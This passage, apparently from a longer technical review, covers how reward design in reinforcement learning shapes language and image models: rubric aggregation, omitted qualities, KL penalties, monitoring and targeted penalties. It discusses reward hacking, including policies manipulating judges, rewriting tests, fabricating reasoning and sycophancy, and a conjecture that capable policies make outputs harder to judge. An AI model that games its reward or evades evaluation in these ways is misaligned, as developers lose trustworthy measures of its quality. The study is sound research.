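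*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows why that matters. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage of HealthBench's detailed rubrics and appropriateness. Appropriateness is measured with criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an urgent referral. The middle four rows of the table use the same criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
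|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria, each with a veto | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One verdict on all criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last row is the paper's own method, ProRubric, which rewrites each group of criteria as one description and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. Edits to the untrained model's answers suggest why summing did worst. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but left the grouped reward almost unchanged. Deleting the most important advice lowered the summed reward by only 0.9 points.

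Changing how the scores were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The paper attributes the remaining loss to the sum across groups, which still lets an answer make up for failing one group by passing another. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single verdict and a one-group version of ProRubric involve no such sum, yet they reached only 36.7 and 36.9. A strict veto was not essential, since partial credit within groups did about as well, with 36.3. The improvement apparently came from no longer scoring each item in isolation.

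With a single verdict, the developer can no longer see which item an answer failed, and the judge's general impression of the answer may affect the score more. On scientific questions, where the criteria required specific derivations, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while a verdict on the original list and simple grouping each recovered at most 3.2.

### When few answers pass

A gate on a difficult criterion gives a weak policy little to learn from. If 10% of its answers are correct, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and every answer in those groups gets a gated reward of zero. The gate weakens the signal from secondary criteria even more. If a group has only one correct answer, a bonus for that answer's clarity has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The policy can therefore learn about clarity only from groups with at least two correct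 answers, which make up 19% of groups at 10% accuracy and 96% at 50%.

Vetoes become strict quickly as criteria are added. If a policy passes each of five independent criteria half the time, it passes all five in 3% of its answers, and 78% of groups of eight contain no success. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives how much the policy gains from improving on one criterion $i$ in a group with total weight $w$:

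$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = w \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of passing criterion $j$, and the weights of all groups add up to 1. In the example, each criterion has a sixteenth of the influence it would have if the policy always passed the other four.

Requiring an answer to pass every criterion also compounds judging errors. If each of five judges wrongly fails a good answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a good answer passes all five only 59% of the time. Pass marks also discard differences between answers on the same side of the mark. When scores are added together, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps graded scores but levels them off at the group's typical high and low values. This stops a criterion from dominating the sum merely because its scores are more spread out.

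Losing signal doesn't always do much harm. When ProRubric put all its criteria into one group, the rewards were identical within about two thirds of the rollout groups, which therefore gave the policy no training signal. Appropriateness was still as high as with several groups of criteria, and coverage was only 1.5 points lower. For harder tasks, Verma recommends first training the policy on example answers, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. Verma's gate depended on partial credit, since F1 was above zero for many answers that were not fully correct.

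## What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

Gates, vetoes and priorities govern trade-offs between criteria already in the reward, so they don't protect qualities the reward leaves out. The case for broad rewards rests mainly on what happens to those qualities. Formal versions of this case assume that resources are limited, so a policy rewarded for only some qualities will improve them by taking resources from the rest.

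### A world with more qualities than the reward covers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, each a number measuring one thing a person values. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but the attributes draw on shared resources, so only some combinations are possible. An AI system changes the world step by step to increase a proxy, which rises with J of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

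Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which stands for the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values.

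| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because giving up a little diversity frees enough attention for a lot of engagement. Later, the lost diversity lowers utility more than the added engagement raises it, but the system keeps reducing diversity. The final gain of 0.1 in the proxy lowers utility by almost 2 points.

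Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in some final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an attribute were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. The harm depends on how low the attribute can go. In their recommender example the minimum is 0, and each attribute added to the proxy raises the final utility, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

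Their main theorem covers worlds where attributes can fall much further. It assumes that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be closed and bounded.) Then, for any utility level, however low, optimising a proxy that omits even one attribute ends below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every optimisation algorithm, and the assumption is necessary as well as sufficient for the result.

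Suppose three attributes share 3 units of a resource, and an attribute with $s$ units contributes $1 - e^{-s}$ to utility. Equal shares give a utility of 1.9. If the proxy omits one attribute, the final utility is 1.6 when that attribute can't fall below 0, −4.6 when it can fall to −2, and −52 when it can fall to −4.

The theorem strongly supports the claim that omissions are dangerous. It gives only weak support for adding criteria, because it applies to every incomplete proxy, whether the reward covers two of 40 valued qualities or 39.

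It also assumes that the system optimises the proxy as far as possible, but developers stop training after some number of steps. Finally, it assumes that raising one attribute always uses up resources that the others need. Some qualities of an answer do compete, such as brevity and completeness, but others improve together, as accuracy and clarity did when Lu and Jiang rewarded accuracy alone.

### Remedies that keep the reward narrow

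Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its current value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard, because the system would have to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things, but they do not recommend adding attributes to the reward instead.

Their other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy. At each update, the person includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent:

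$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $U$ is utility and $C$ measures resource use. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates, each round raises utility until the J+1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. The assumption about waste is essential because a wasteful system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off at once.

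In the recommender example, an attribute with value $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$. Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes with 0.07, so the designers' narrow proxy is right at first. When all four attributes reach a value of 5, their sensitivities are equal and the system should stop optimizing that proxy. The designers mistakenly kept using it.

With both remedies together, a proxy that contains only the most and the least sensitive attribute at any time leads to the best possible state. This result favors targeted rewards over broad ones, but the person still has to observe the system broadly enough to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those outside the reward.

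### Effort that moves to the scored qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, a policy divides a limited budget of effort among $N$ qualities, with diminishing returns on each, and the reward covers $K$ of them. The policy behaves as if it gave quality $i$ the weight

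$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the reward covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is how much the developer values the quality and $r_i$ is its weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the policy follows the reward instead of the developer's real goal. Wang and Huang prove that whenever the reward omits a quality, the policy never gives that quality more than the ideal effort and generally gives it less. The total value then falls short of the best achievable.

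Suppose the mathematics assistant has 900 tokens to divide among accuracy, clarity and candour (admitting which steps are uncertain). Each quality equals the square root of the tokens spent on it, and the developer values all three equally. λ is 0.5, and the reward gives each scored quality its true weight.

| Reward covers | Tokens for accuracy | Tokens for clarity | Tokens for candour | Total value |
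|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 300 | 300 | 300 | 52.0 |
| Accuracy and clarity | 400 | 400 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy only | 600 | 150 | 150 | 49.0 |

Compared with the complete reward, leaving out candour cuts the tokens spent on candour by two thirds but lowers the total value by only 4%. The table also shows that when clarity joins accuracy in the reward, the total rises by a point, but candour falls from 150 tokens to 100, because the new criterion draws effort from every other quality, whether scored or not. If candour were worth three times as much as each of the others, the total would be 96.2 with accuracy alone in the reward and 94.6 with accuracy and clarity. Adding a criterion that the developer values and measures perfectly can therefore make the result worse if something more important remains unscored.

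Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, because tools interact in pairs. If one pair in five interacts, a system with 10 tools has at least 19 qualities to check, and one with 50 tools has at least 295. If the reward covers one quality per tool, coverage falls from 53% to 17%. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit.

The fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the growing harm does not. Their proof relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls. They cite their first result for this, but that result shows only that some distortion exists. In a version of the example above with many equally valued qualities, the policy loses 5.7% of the achievable value when the reward covers a third of them, and 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. The loss shrinks because, if each criterion keeps the same weight, a reward that covers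 a tiny share of the qualities hardly changes how the policy divides its effort.

They also propose predicting which qualities will suffer with an index, the ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, and claim that a scored quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. This can also fail, because effort depends on how a quality's index compares with the others. If the reward covered only accuracy, at a weight of 0.9, the index for accuracy would be 0.95, yet the policy would use 579 tokens on it, almost twice the ideal.

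### Whether one overall score covers everything

Wang and Huang argue that a single judge rating the whole answer would not cover every unlisted quality, because a single score provides only one dimension of feedback ($K = 1$), however complex the judge is. The policy can then improve in only one direction, and the score does not control any change at right angles to that direction.

In the main argument, $K$ is the number of qualities that affect the reward, but in this reply it is the number of scores the judge outputs. By that count, a weighted sum of forty criteria also has $K = 1$, so the objection would apply equally to the broad rewards it is meant to support. In their own model, an overall score that gave every quality its true weight would lead to the ideal division of effort. Changes that didn't affect this score would be harmless, because they would leave the total value unchanged.

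An overall score covers a quality only if the judge notices it and weighs it properly, and the score alone doesn't show whether this happened. Whether this makes overall scores worse in practice is an empirical question. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, one overall rating based on the full rubric did better than adding up scores for the individual items.

Wang and Huang present their last two claims as conjectures. One is that beyond some level of capability, a policy starts putting effort into making its outputs harder to judge. The other is that making the policy more capable could then make the outcome worse for its developer. They give a partial argument for both conjectures but no proof, and they report no experiments for any of their claims. They suggest testing the same model with more and more tools and measuring the qualities that the reward leaves out.

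### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers a looser theory, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses them into a score $e = C(z)$. Answers that differ in these features can then get the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final result can't distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one.

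The hypothesis combines three processes. First, compression creates blind spots in the reward. Training then pushes the policy into them, because high scores are easier to achieve there than real quality. Finally, the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other, which may entrench the blind spots instead of removing them. The survey uses this scheme to organise known cases of reward hacking, from padded answers and fabricated reasoning to manipulating the judge and rewriting the tests.

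The survey sometimes calls reward hacking inevitable, but the hypothesis is a framework for organising evidence, not a proven theorem. Compressing value into a single number can't be the problem by itself, since the survey also writes the true value of an answer as a single number. The harm comes from giving the same score to answers of different value, so an extra criterion helps only if it separates those answers. Only the first force is a reason to add criteria. The second is a reason to optimise less, and the third is a reason to renew the evaluator.

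### Robot video with one measure or three

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) tests narrow rewards on a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see as the robot moves. The model generates video in short clips, each based on the previous ones, so errors accumulate. The reward compares the generated frames with real footage using three metrics. PSNR measures differences between pixels, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts. Higher scores are better for PSNR and SSIM, while lower scores are better for LPIPS.

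| Measure | Rewarding SSIM | Rewarding PSNR | Rewarding LPIPS | Rewarding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM, external cameras | 0.872 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.872 |
| SSIM, wrist camera | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.721 |
| PSNR, external cameras | 25.40 | 25.57 | 25.17 | 25.52 |
| PSNR, wrist camera | 20.24 | 20.45 | 19.90 | 20.40 |
| LPIPS, external cameras | 0.1178 | 0.1189 | 0.1156 | 0.1162 |
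| LPIPS, wrist camera | 0.3516 | 0.3544 | 0.3242 | 0.3387 |

Each single-measure reward came first on its own measure, with one tie, but did worse than the combined reward on most of the others. The combined reward came first or second on every measure. The theories predict this pattern, but the differences are small. In a slightly longer test, training with the combined reward raised PSNR by 1.40 on the external cameras and 1.59 on the wrist camera. With a reward for LPIPS alone, PSNR was 0.35 and 0.50 lower than with the combined reward, but probably still higher than the original model's.

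The comparison also favours the combined reward because the test uses the same three measures that the reward combines. An independent judgement would show whether combining them makes better videos or only a better compromise between the measures. Bardhan and colleagues asked people to rate videos, and the raters preferred the trained model's 80% of the time, but they compared them only with the original model's.

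In the same paper, an overall score missed an important quality. HPSv3 is a learned model that rates how well an image matches a text prompt and how much people would like it, but it can't check whether a video follows the robot's movements. When Bardhan and colleagues used it as the reward, LPIPS was worse than with their own reward (0.193 compared with 0.181), and each training step took three times as long.

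### Rewarding only the final answer

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a small language model on invented stories in which objects change hands, break and get repaired. In deductive tasks, the model works out, for example, who has an object at the end. In abductive tasks, it works backwards to infer a hidden event or initial fact. Two other types of task involve kinship rules.

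A wrong final answer earned no reward. A correct one earned

$$R = (1-\omega) + \omega P$$

where $P$ is 1 if the model's reasoning matched the reference step by step, and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues tried six values of ω on two mixtures of training data. With ω = 0, which rewards only the final answer, performance on abductive tasks fell below that of the untrained model in both mixtures. Setting ω to 0.2 was enough to recover it, and deductive tasks improved most at 0.8.

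This is the clearest case here of a narrow reward leaving a model worse than it started, but the test counts a response as correct only if its reasoning also matches the reference. A policy that learned to find the missing event with different reasoning would score worse even if its answers were as good as before. The experiment therefore shows that something the reward ignored got worse, but not that the answers did.

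The model had only 107 million parameters, and each result comes from one run. Abductive reasoning also got worse for reasons unrelated to the reward. Even with the usual process weight of 0.8, six of ten data mixtures significantly reduced the share of abductive problems the model could solve within 128 attempts, when tested on difficulty levels missing from the mixture.

The process criterion helped here, but a score for reasoning quality lowered the average performance of Zhang and colleagues' image model. A likely reason is that a program can compare steps in an artificial world exactly, while a subjective judge scored the image model. Other evidence also counts against very narrow training signals. Verma's search agent collapsed when only answer overlap was rewarded, and the reward models resisted hacking better after training on several attributes.

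### Adding the quality to the reward

Adding a quality to the reward may not be the best choice, even if omitting it is dangerous. By the covariance law, a quality left out of the reward declines if its score $r_u$ covaries negatively with the reward. Giving it a weight $w_u$ adds $w_u \text{Var}(r_u)$ to its progress. But the same weight adds $w_u \text{Cov}(r_u, r_k)$ to the progress of every other criterion $k$, and this term is negative for criteria that conflict with the quality, which hinders them.

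In the earlier example of 100 rollouts for one problem, a reward for accuracy alone would make answers longer. Adding concision at equal weight prevents this but cuts accuracy's covariance with the reward from +0.09 to +0.04, which more than halves the progress on accuracy. A weight of 0.2 leaves that covariance at +0.08 and is just enough to stop concision from declining. Preserving a quality therefore takes much less weight than improving it. A constraint adjusts this weight automatically. The law is only a rough guide, since it failed to predict several of the declines that Lu and Jiang observed.

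### Monitoring it instead

A developer can also leave the quality out of the reward, measure it regularly on separate prompts, and stop or change the training if it falls. The measure then adds no noise to the updates, and the policy gets no reward for exploiting its flaws. The developer can also use a slow and expensive measure, such as a panel of experts who read a hundred answers a week. The protection is weaker if the developer tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best on the measure, since that also optimises it.

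In the recommender example, monitoring is enough for the developer to stop at a utility of 20. But monitoring can only reveal a decline. If a policy can become more accurate only by becoming less candid, the developer must still choose between accuracy and candour. Like a criterion, monitoring also requires someone to name the quality in advance. OpenAI's release tests for its April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy. A sycophancy test could have blocked the release without any change to the reward, but only if someone had made it part of the release decision.

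### Limiting how far training moves the policy

Qualities that nobody has thought of need a different kind of protection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from flawed objectives. In language models, the usual limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model:

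$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D$$

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which protects every quality that model has, including those no one can name. For any quality scored from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average score changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. If $D$ is 0.02, no quality's average score can fall by more than 0.1.

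In practice the guarantee is usually too weak to help. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.004 per token gives $D = 2$ for a 500-token answer, and the bound then allows any change. The penalty also restricts good changes as well as bad ones. A policy held close to a model that makes arithmetic errors will still make many of them.

In the experiments on narrow rewards, Zhu and colleagues' standard settings include a penalty with β = 0.001, so performance on the abductive tasks probably declined despite it. Bardhan and colleagues found that a penalty improved five of their six results, although their reward already covered all the measures involved. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a larger effect than the penalty. Tripling it lowered PSNR on the external cameras by 0.50, compared with 0.35 when the reward left out PSNR and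 used only LPIPS.

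## Aiming the reward at an observed failing

A developer who sees a policy fail in a particular way can add a criterion for that failing and leave the rest of the reward alone. Recent papers each carry out parts of this, and together the parts make a procedure with six steps:

1. Find the failing by reading the policy's answers, or by having another model read them.
2. Check that a score detects it. Given pairs of answers of which only one has the failing, the score should prefer the other.
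3. Test whether the new score conflicts with the criteria already in the reward.
4. Add it, with a weight or gate that suits the result of that test.
5. Keep measuring qualities that the reward leaves out.
6. Retire the criterion once nearly every rollout meets it, and bring it back if the failing returns.

Suppose the mathematics assistant often applies theorems without checking their conditions, and the developer considers adding a criterion for checking them. If a judge prefers the careful solution in only 55 of 100 pairs, its score would add mostly noise to the reward. If it prefers the careful solution in 90, the score is usable, but checking conditions makes solutions longer, so the new criterion will probably conflict with concision. The developer then has to decide how much extra length is acceptable and monitor qualities, such as candour, that neither criterion covers. OpenAI's GPT-4o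 update went wrong at the fifth step because the tests required for release did not cover sycophancy.

### A flaw that every reward missed

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) went through several of these steps for Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text. They trained it with three kinds of reward. HPS predicts which images people will like, Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present, and a fine-tuned language model judges whether the image matches the prompt. Whether trained with any one of these rewards or with HPS and Grounding DINO combined, the model produced images with artifacts such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

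They then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one flawed by artifacts and one clean, and measured how often a reward scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half. Eight existing rewards got between 0.39 and 0.68. With this many pairs, guessing would usually give between 0.43 and 0.57, so HPS, at 0.53, did no better than guessing. Two measures of visual quality, at 0.39 and 0.42, scored the flawed image higher more often than the clean one. Adding more rewards of these kinds would have been very unlikely to fix the problem.

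The new score, ArtifactReward, comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text as input. The score is the model's probability of "no" relative to "yes" in response to a question about whether an image contains artifacts. Hong and colleagues refined the question's wording automatically on about 200 labelled images, keeping the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. The score reached 0.80 on the pairs, though this figure would be too high if the pairs overlapped with the images used for the refinement.

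The table shows results for the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o as the judge. T2I-R1 is an earlier method that combines four rewards, including all three described above.

| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.568 |
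| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| T2I-R1 and ArtifactReward | 0.344 | 0.558 | 0.520 |

Adding Grounding DINO to HPS raised realism by 0.03, while adding ArtifactReward raised it by 0.12. Two rewards, one aimed at the known flaw, also produced more realistic images than four general ones. But the four general rewards produced images that matched the prompt better, and the benchmark's overall score was highest with all five rewards.

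Across two model sizes and five base rewards, ArtifactReward improved realism in all ten cases and lowered the aesthetic score in seven. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colour, which would make the drop acceptable. The result still shows that a criterion can fix one failing while reducing a quality that another criterion rewards.

### Predicting conflict before training

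Training a policy just to learn whether two criteria conflict takes a lot of compute. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two measurements that take less. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in the training data for which the preferred answer differs between the two criteria. The score correlation is the correlation between a reward model's scores on the two criteria, computed over the starting model's answers to 400 prompts, with one answer per prompt.

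They then trained models with a version of DPO that weights helpfulness against a second criterion. A person had rated the answers in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 had rated those in UltraFeedback. The last column of the table shows the weights at which both criteria improved over the starting model.

| Criterion paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
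| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | At every weight |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | At every weight |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | At 2 of 5 weights |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | At one weight |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | Never |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | Never |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 0.88 | 0.16 | Never |
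| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | Never |

On HelpSteer, the measurements mostly predicted the outcome. On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that both criteria would improve, but the second criterion got worse at every weight. The trained models had begun to write very long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words per answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a setting that suppresses repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. At least part of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text or how the reward model scored repetition.

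The conflict rate was a better warning sign than the correlation. The three UltraFeedback pairs had rates of 0.16 to 0.19, close to the 0.20 for complexity, where joint improvement was already unreliable. The correlation may have failed because it compares answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy problem score 0.9 and 0.8 for accuracy, and 0.7 and 0.8 for concision. Two answers to a hard problem score 0.3 and 0.2 for accuracy, and 0.1 and 0.2 for concision. The correlation between the two criteria over all four answers is 0.95, but for each problem the more accurate answer is less concise.

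A developer can avoid this by sampling several answers per prompt and computing the covariance within each prompt, the quantity used in the covariance law. The result can change during training, so the developer needs to repeat the test. Tsoi and Dönmez's evidence is limited because they did only one training run per model and used only two criteria at a time.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* measures how often two reward models rank a pair of answers the same way, using answers from a model trained for neither criterion. Unrelated scores would agree about half the time.

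| Criteria | Data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% |
| The same, with another reward model for quality | Reddit posts | 43.8% |

For the last pair, a policy gave nearly identical answers whichever criterion its instructions favoured, so there was almost no trade-off. Low agreement is harder to interpret. The harmlessness model gave high scores for refusing to discuss the benefits of yogurt, so the 26% agreement partly reflects a bad score. A developer who finds low agreement should inspect both scores before concluding that the qualities themselves conflict.

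### Finding the cheapest set of criteria

A developer may have many possible measurements for one failing. Shi and Knox turn the choice between them into a problem from graph theory. Each measurement is a point in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and has a cost. The developer marks the measurements that the reward must account for. A chosen set $S$ covers a measurement $v$ if

- $v$ is in $S$, or
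- $v$ has causes in the diagram and $S$ covers all of them.

The task is to find the cheapest set that covers everything marked.

Suppose the mathematics assistant's developer wants to account for whether a student understands the solution and whether the student solves the next problem. Correct steps and explained steps together cause understanding, which in turn causes the student to solve the next problem. Measurement costs 1 for correct steps, 3 for explained steps, 10 for understanding, and 8 for solving the next problem. The developer can cover both outcomes by measuring understanding, at a cost of 10, or by measuring whether the steps are correct and explained, at a total cost of only 4.

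Shi and Knox prove that a set is a valid cover exactly when it interrupts every path from a first cause to a marked measurement. Finding the lowest-cost cover is therefore equivalent to finding the narrowest point in a network of pipes. Each measurement becomes a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and the connections between measurements have unlimited capacity. The pipes that limit the maximum flow form the lowest-cost cover, and standard algorithms find them quickly even in large diagrams.

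The method removes redundant criteria, but it relies on a complete diagram. If students also need to know the notation and the diagram omits that arrow, solutions in notation no student can read would still satisfy the cover. Rewarding causes instead of effects can also lead the policy to produce the cause in a form that no longer has the effect, such as explanations that restate each step in other words. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unknown how often either problem would arise.

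A developer can make the reward broad by marking the measurements for every quality that matters, or targeted by marking only those for qualities on which the policy fails.

Shi and Knox also propose fitting the weights by repeatedly asking a person which of two hypothetical outcomes is better. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights. The number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of criteria, so every additional criterion requires more human judgement as well as more computing. The procedure assumes that the answers follow one fixed set of weights, and a single mistaken answer could permanently rule out the correct weights.

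### Criteria that change with the question and the policy

What counts as a failing often depends on the question. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long answers with citations. They compared three ways of scoring the answers, training for 500 steps with each. The first gave the judge the same general instruction for every question. The second used a rubric that a language model wrote from memory for each question. The third also used a rubric for each question, but the language model searched the web before writing it. The table shows results on four benchmarks.

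| Scoring | Scientific literature | Health | Research questions | General research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General instruction | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Rubric per question, from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Rubric per question, after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The average score was higher when the criteria were more specific and better informed. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a generic list did worse than rubrics written for each medical question. But the gains over the starting model came almost entirely from the scientific benchmark. Even with the best rubrics, the average score on the other three benchmarks fell slightly. This pattern is probably because all the training questions in this comparison were scientific.

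In the full method, the rubrics also change during training. At each step, a language model reads the policy's answers to a question, the search results behind them and the existing rubric. It then writes positive items, which reward strengths or facts the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative items, which penalise faults it finds in the answers, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. After scoring the answers, the method drops items on which all answers to a question got the same score. It keeps a fixed number of the remaining items, choosing those whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

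Training without the evolving items lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This is a modest share of the total gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6. The method also works without a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, was both judge and rubric writer, the average rose to 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when GPT-4.1 models did both jobs.

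Ranking items by standard deviation automates the last step of the procedure, because items that every answer satisfies drop out. But it can also favour unreliable items. If a judge passes half the answers at random, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A reliable item that a quarter of the answers satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.43 and would rank lower. ENCORE penalises widely spread ratings for this reason. A developer could combine the two ideas by having the judge score some answers twice and keeping only the items on which its two scores match.

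Shao and colleagues also manually removed the separate reward for good citations after the first 650 steps of the main run. When they continued one run both with and without this reward, the results were comparable. The reward was therefore unnecessary by that point, though the rubrics may still have provided some incentive to cite well.

### Penalties for habits that emerge during training

Some failings don't exist until training creates them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, start from an ordinary reward model and add a penalty whenever the policy seems to be exploiting it. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their rewards. It looks for undesirable habits among the answers that training is about to reinforce, and may propose one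 penalty if the habit appears under at least two prompts. A second check discards proposals that duplicate an existing penalty. The reward then becomes

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if a smaller judge model finds habit $j$ in the answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. Penalties that no sampled answer triggers any more drop out.

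The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories, and measured quality with outside benchmarks.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Stopping early would have avoided most of the decline, but the model trained with penalties was still better at the end of training than the model trained without them was at its best.

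The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured the method, but the final gap was just as large when a different model judged the counselling. A more serious qualification is that about half of the average improvement in counselling came from one of five ratings, which measures whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. Clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19. The penalties mainly removed the annoying habits they targeted and improved the substance of the counselling less.

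Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 preference pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one. The repaired model was about as accurate as before, and a policy trained on it again gained reward while its benchmark score fell. The policy did this mostly through new habits, so fixing the known failings did not make the reward safe to optimise.

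### When more weight on a weak criterion backfires

Instead of adding a criterion, a developer can give more weight to an existing one on which the policy does badly. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on models that turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. A program scores each diagram on three criteria, which together contain 38 measurements:

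- Syntactic quality measures whether the diagram obeys the rules of the notation.
- Pragmatic quality measures whether it is simple enough to read.
- Semantic quality measures how closely it matches a reference diagram.

Semantic quality was clearly the weakest criterion before reinforcement learning, at 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 14B, so a designer targeting an observed failing would emphasise it. The researchers compared equal weights with weights that counted one criterion three times as much as each of the others. They started either from models already fine-tuned on example diagrams or from the original chat models. They ran the equal-weight reward twice, using two programs that compute exactly the same number. The table shows the average score on the emphasised criterion.

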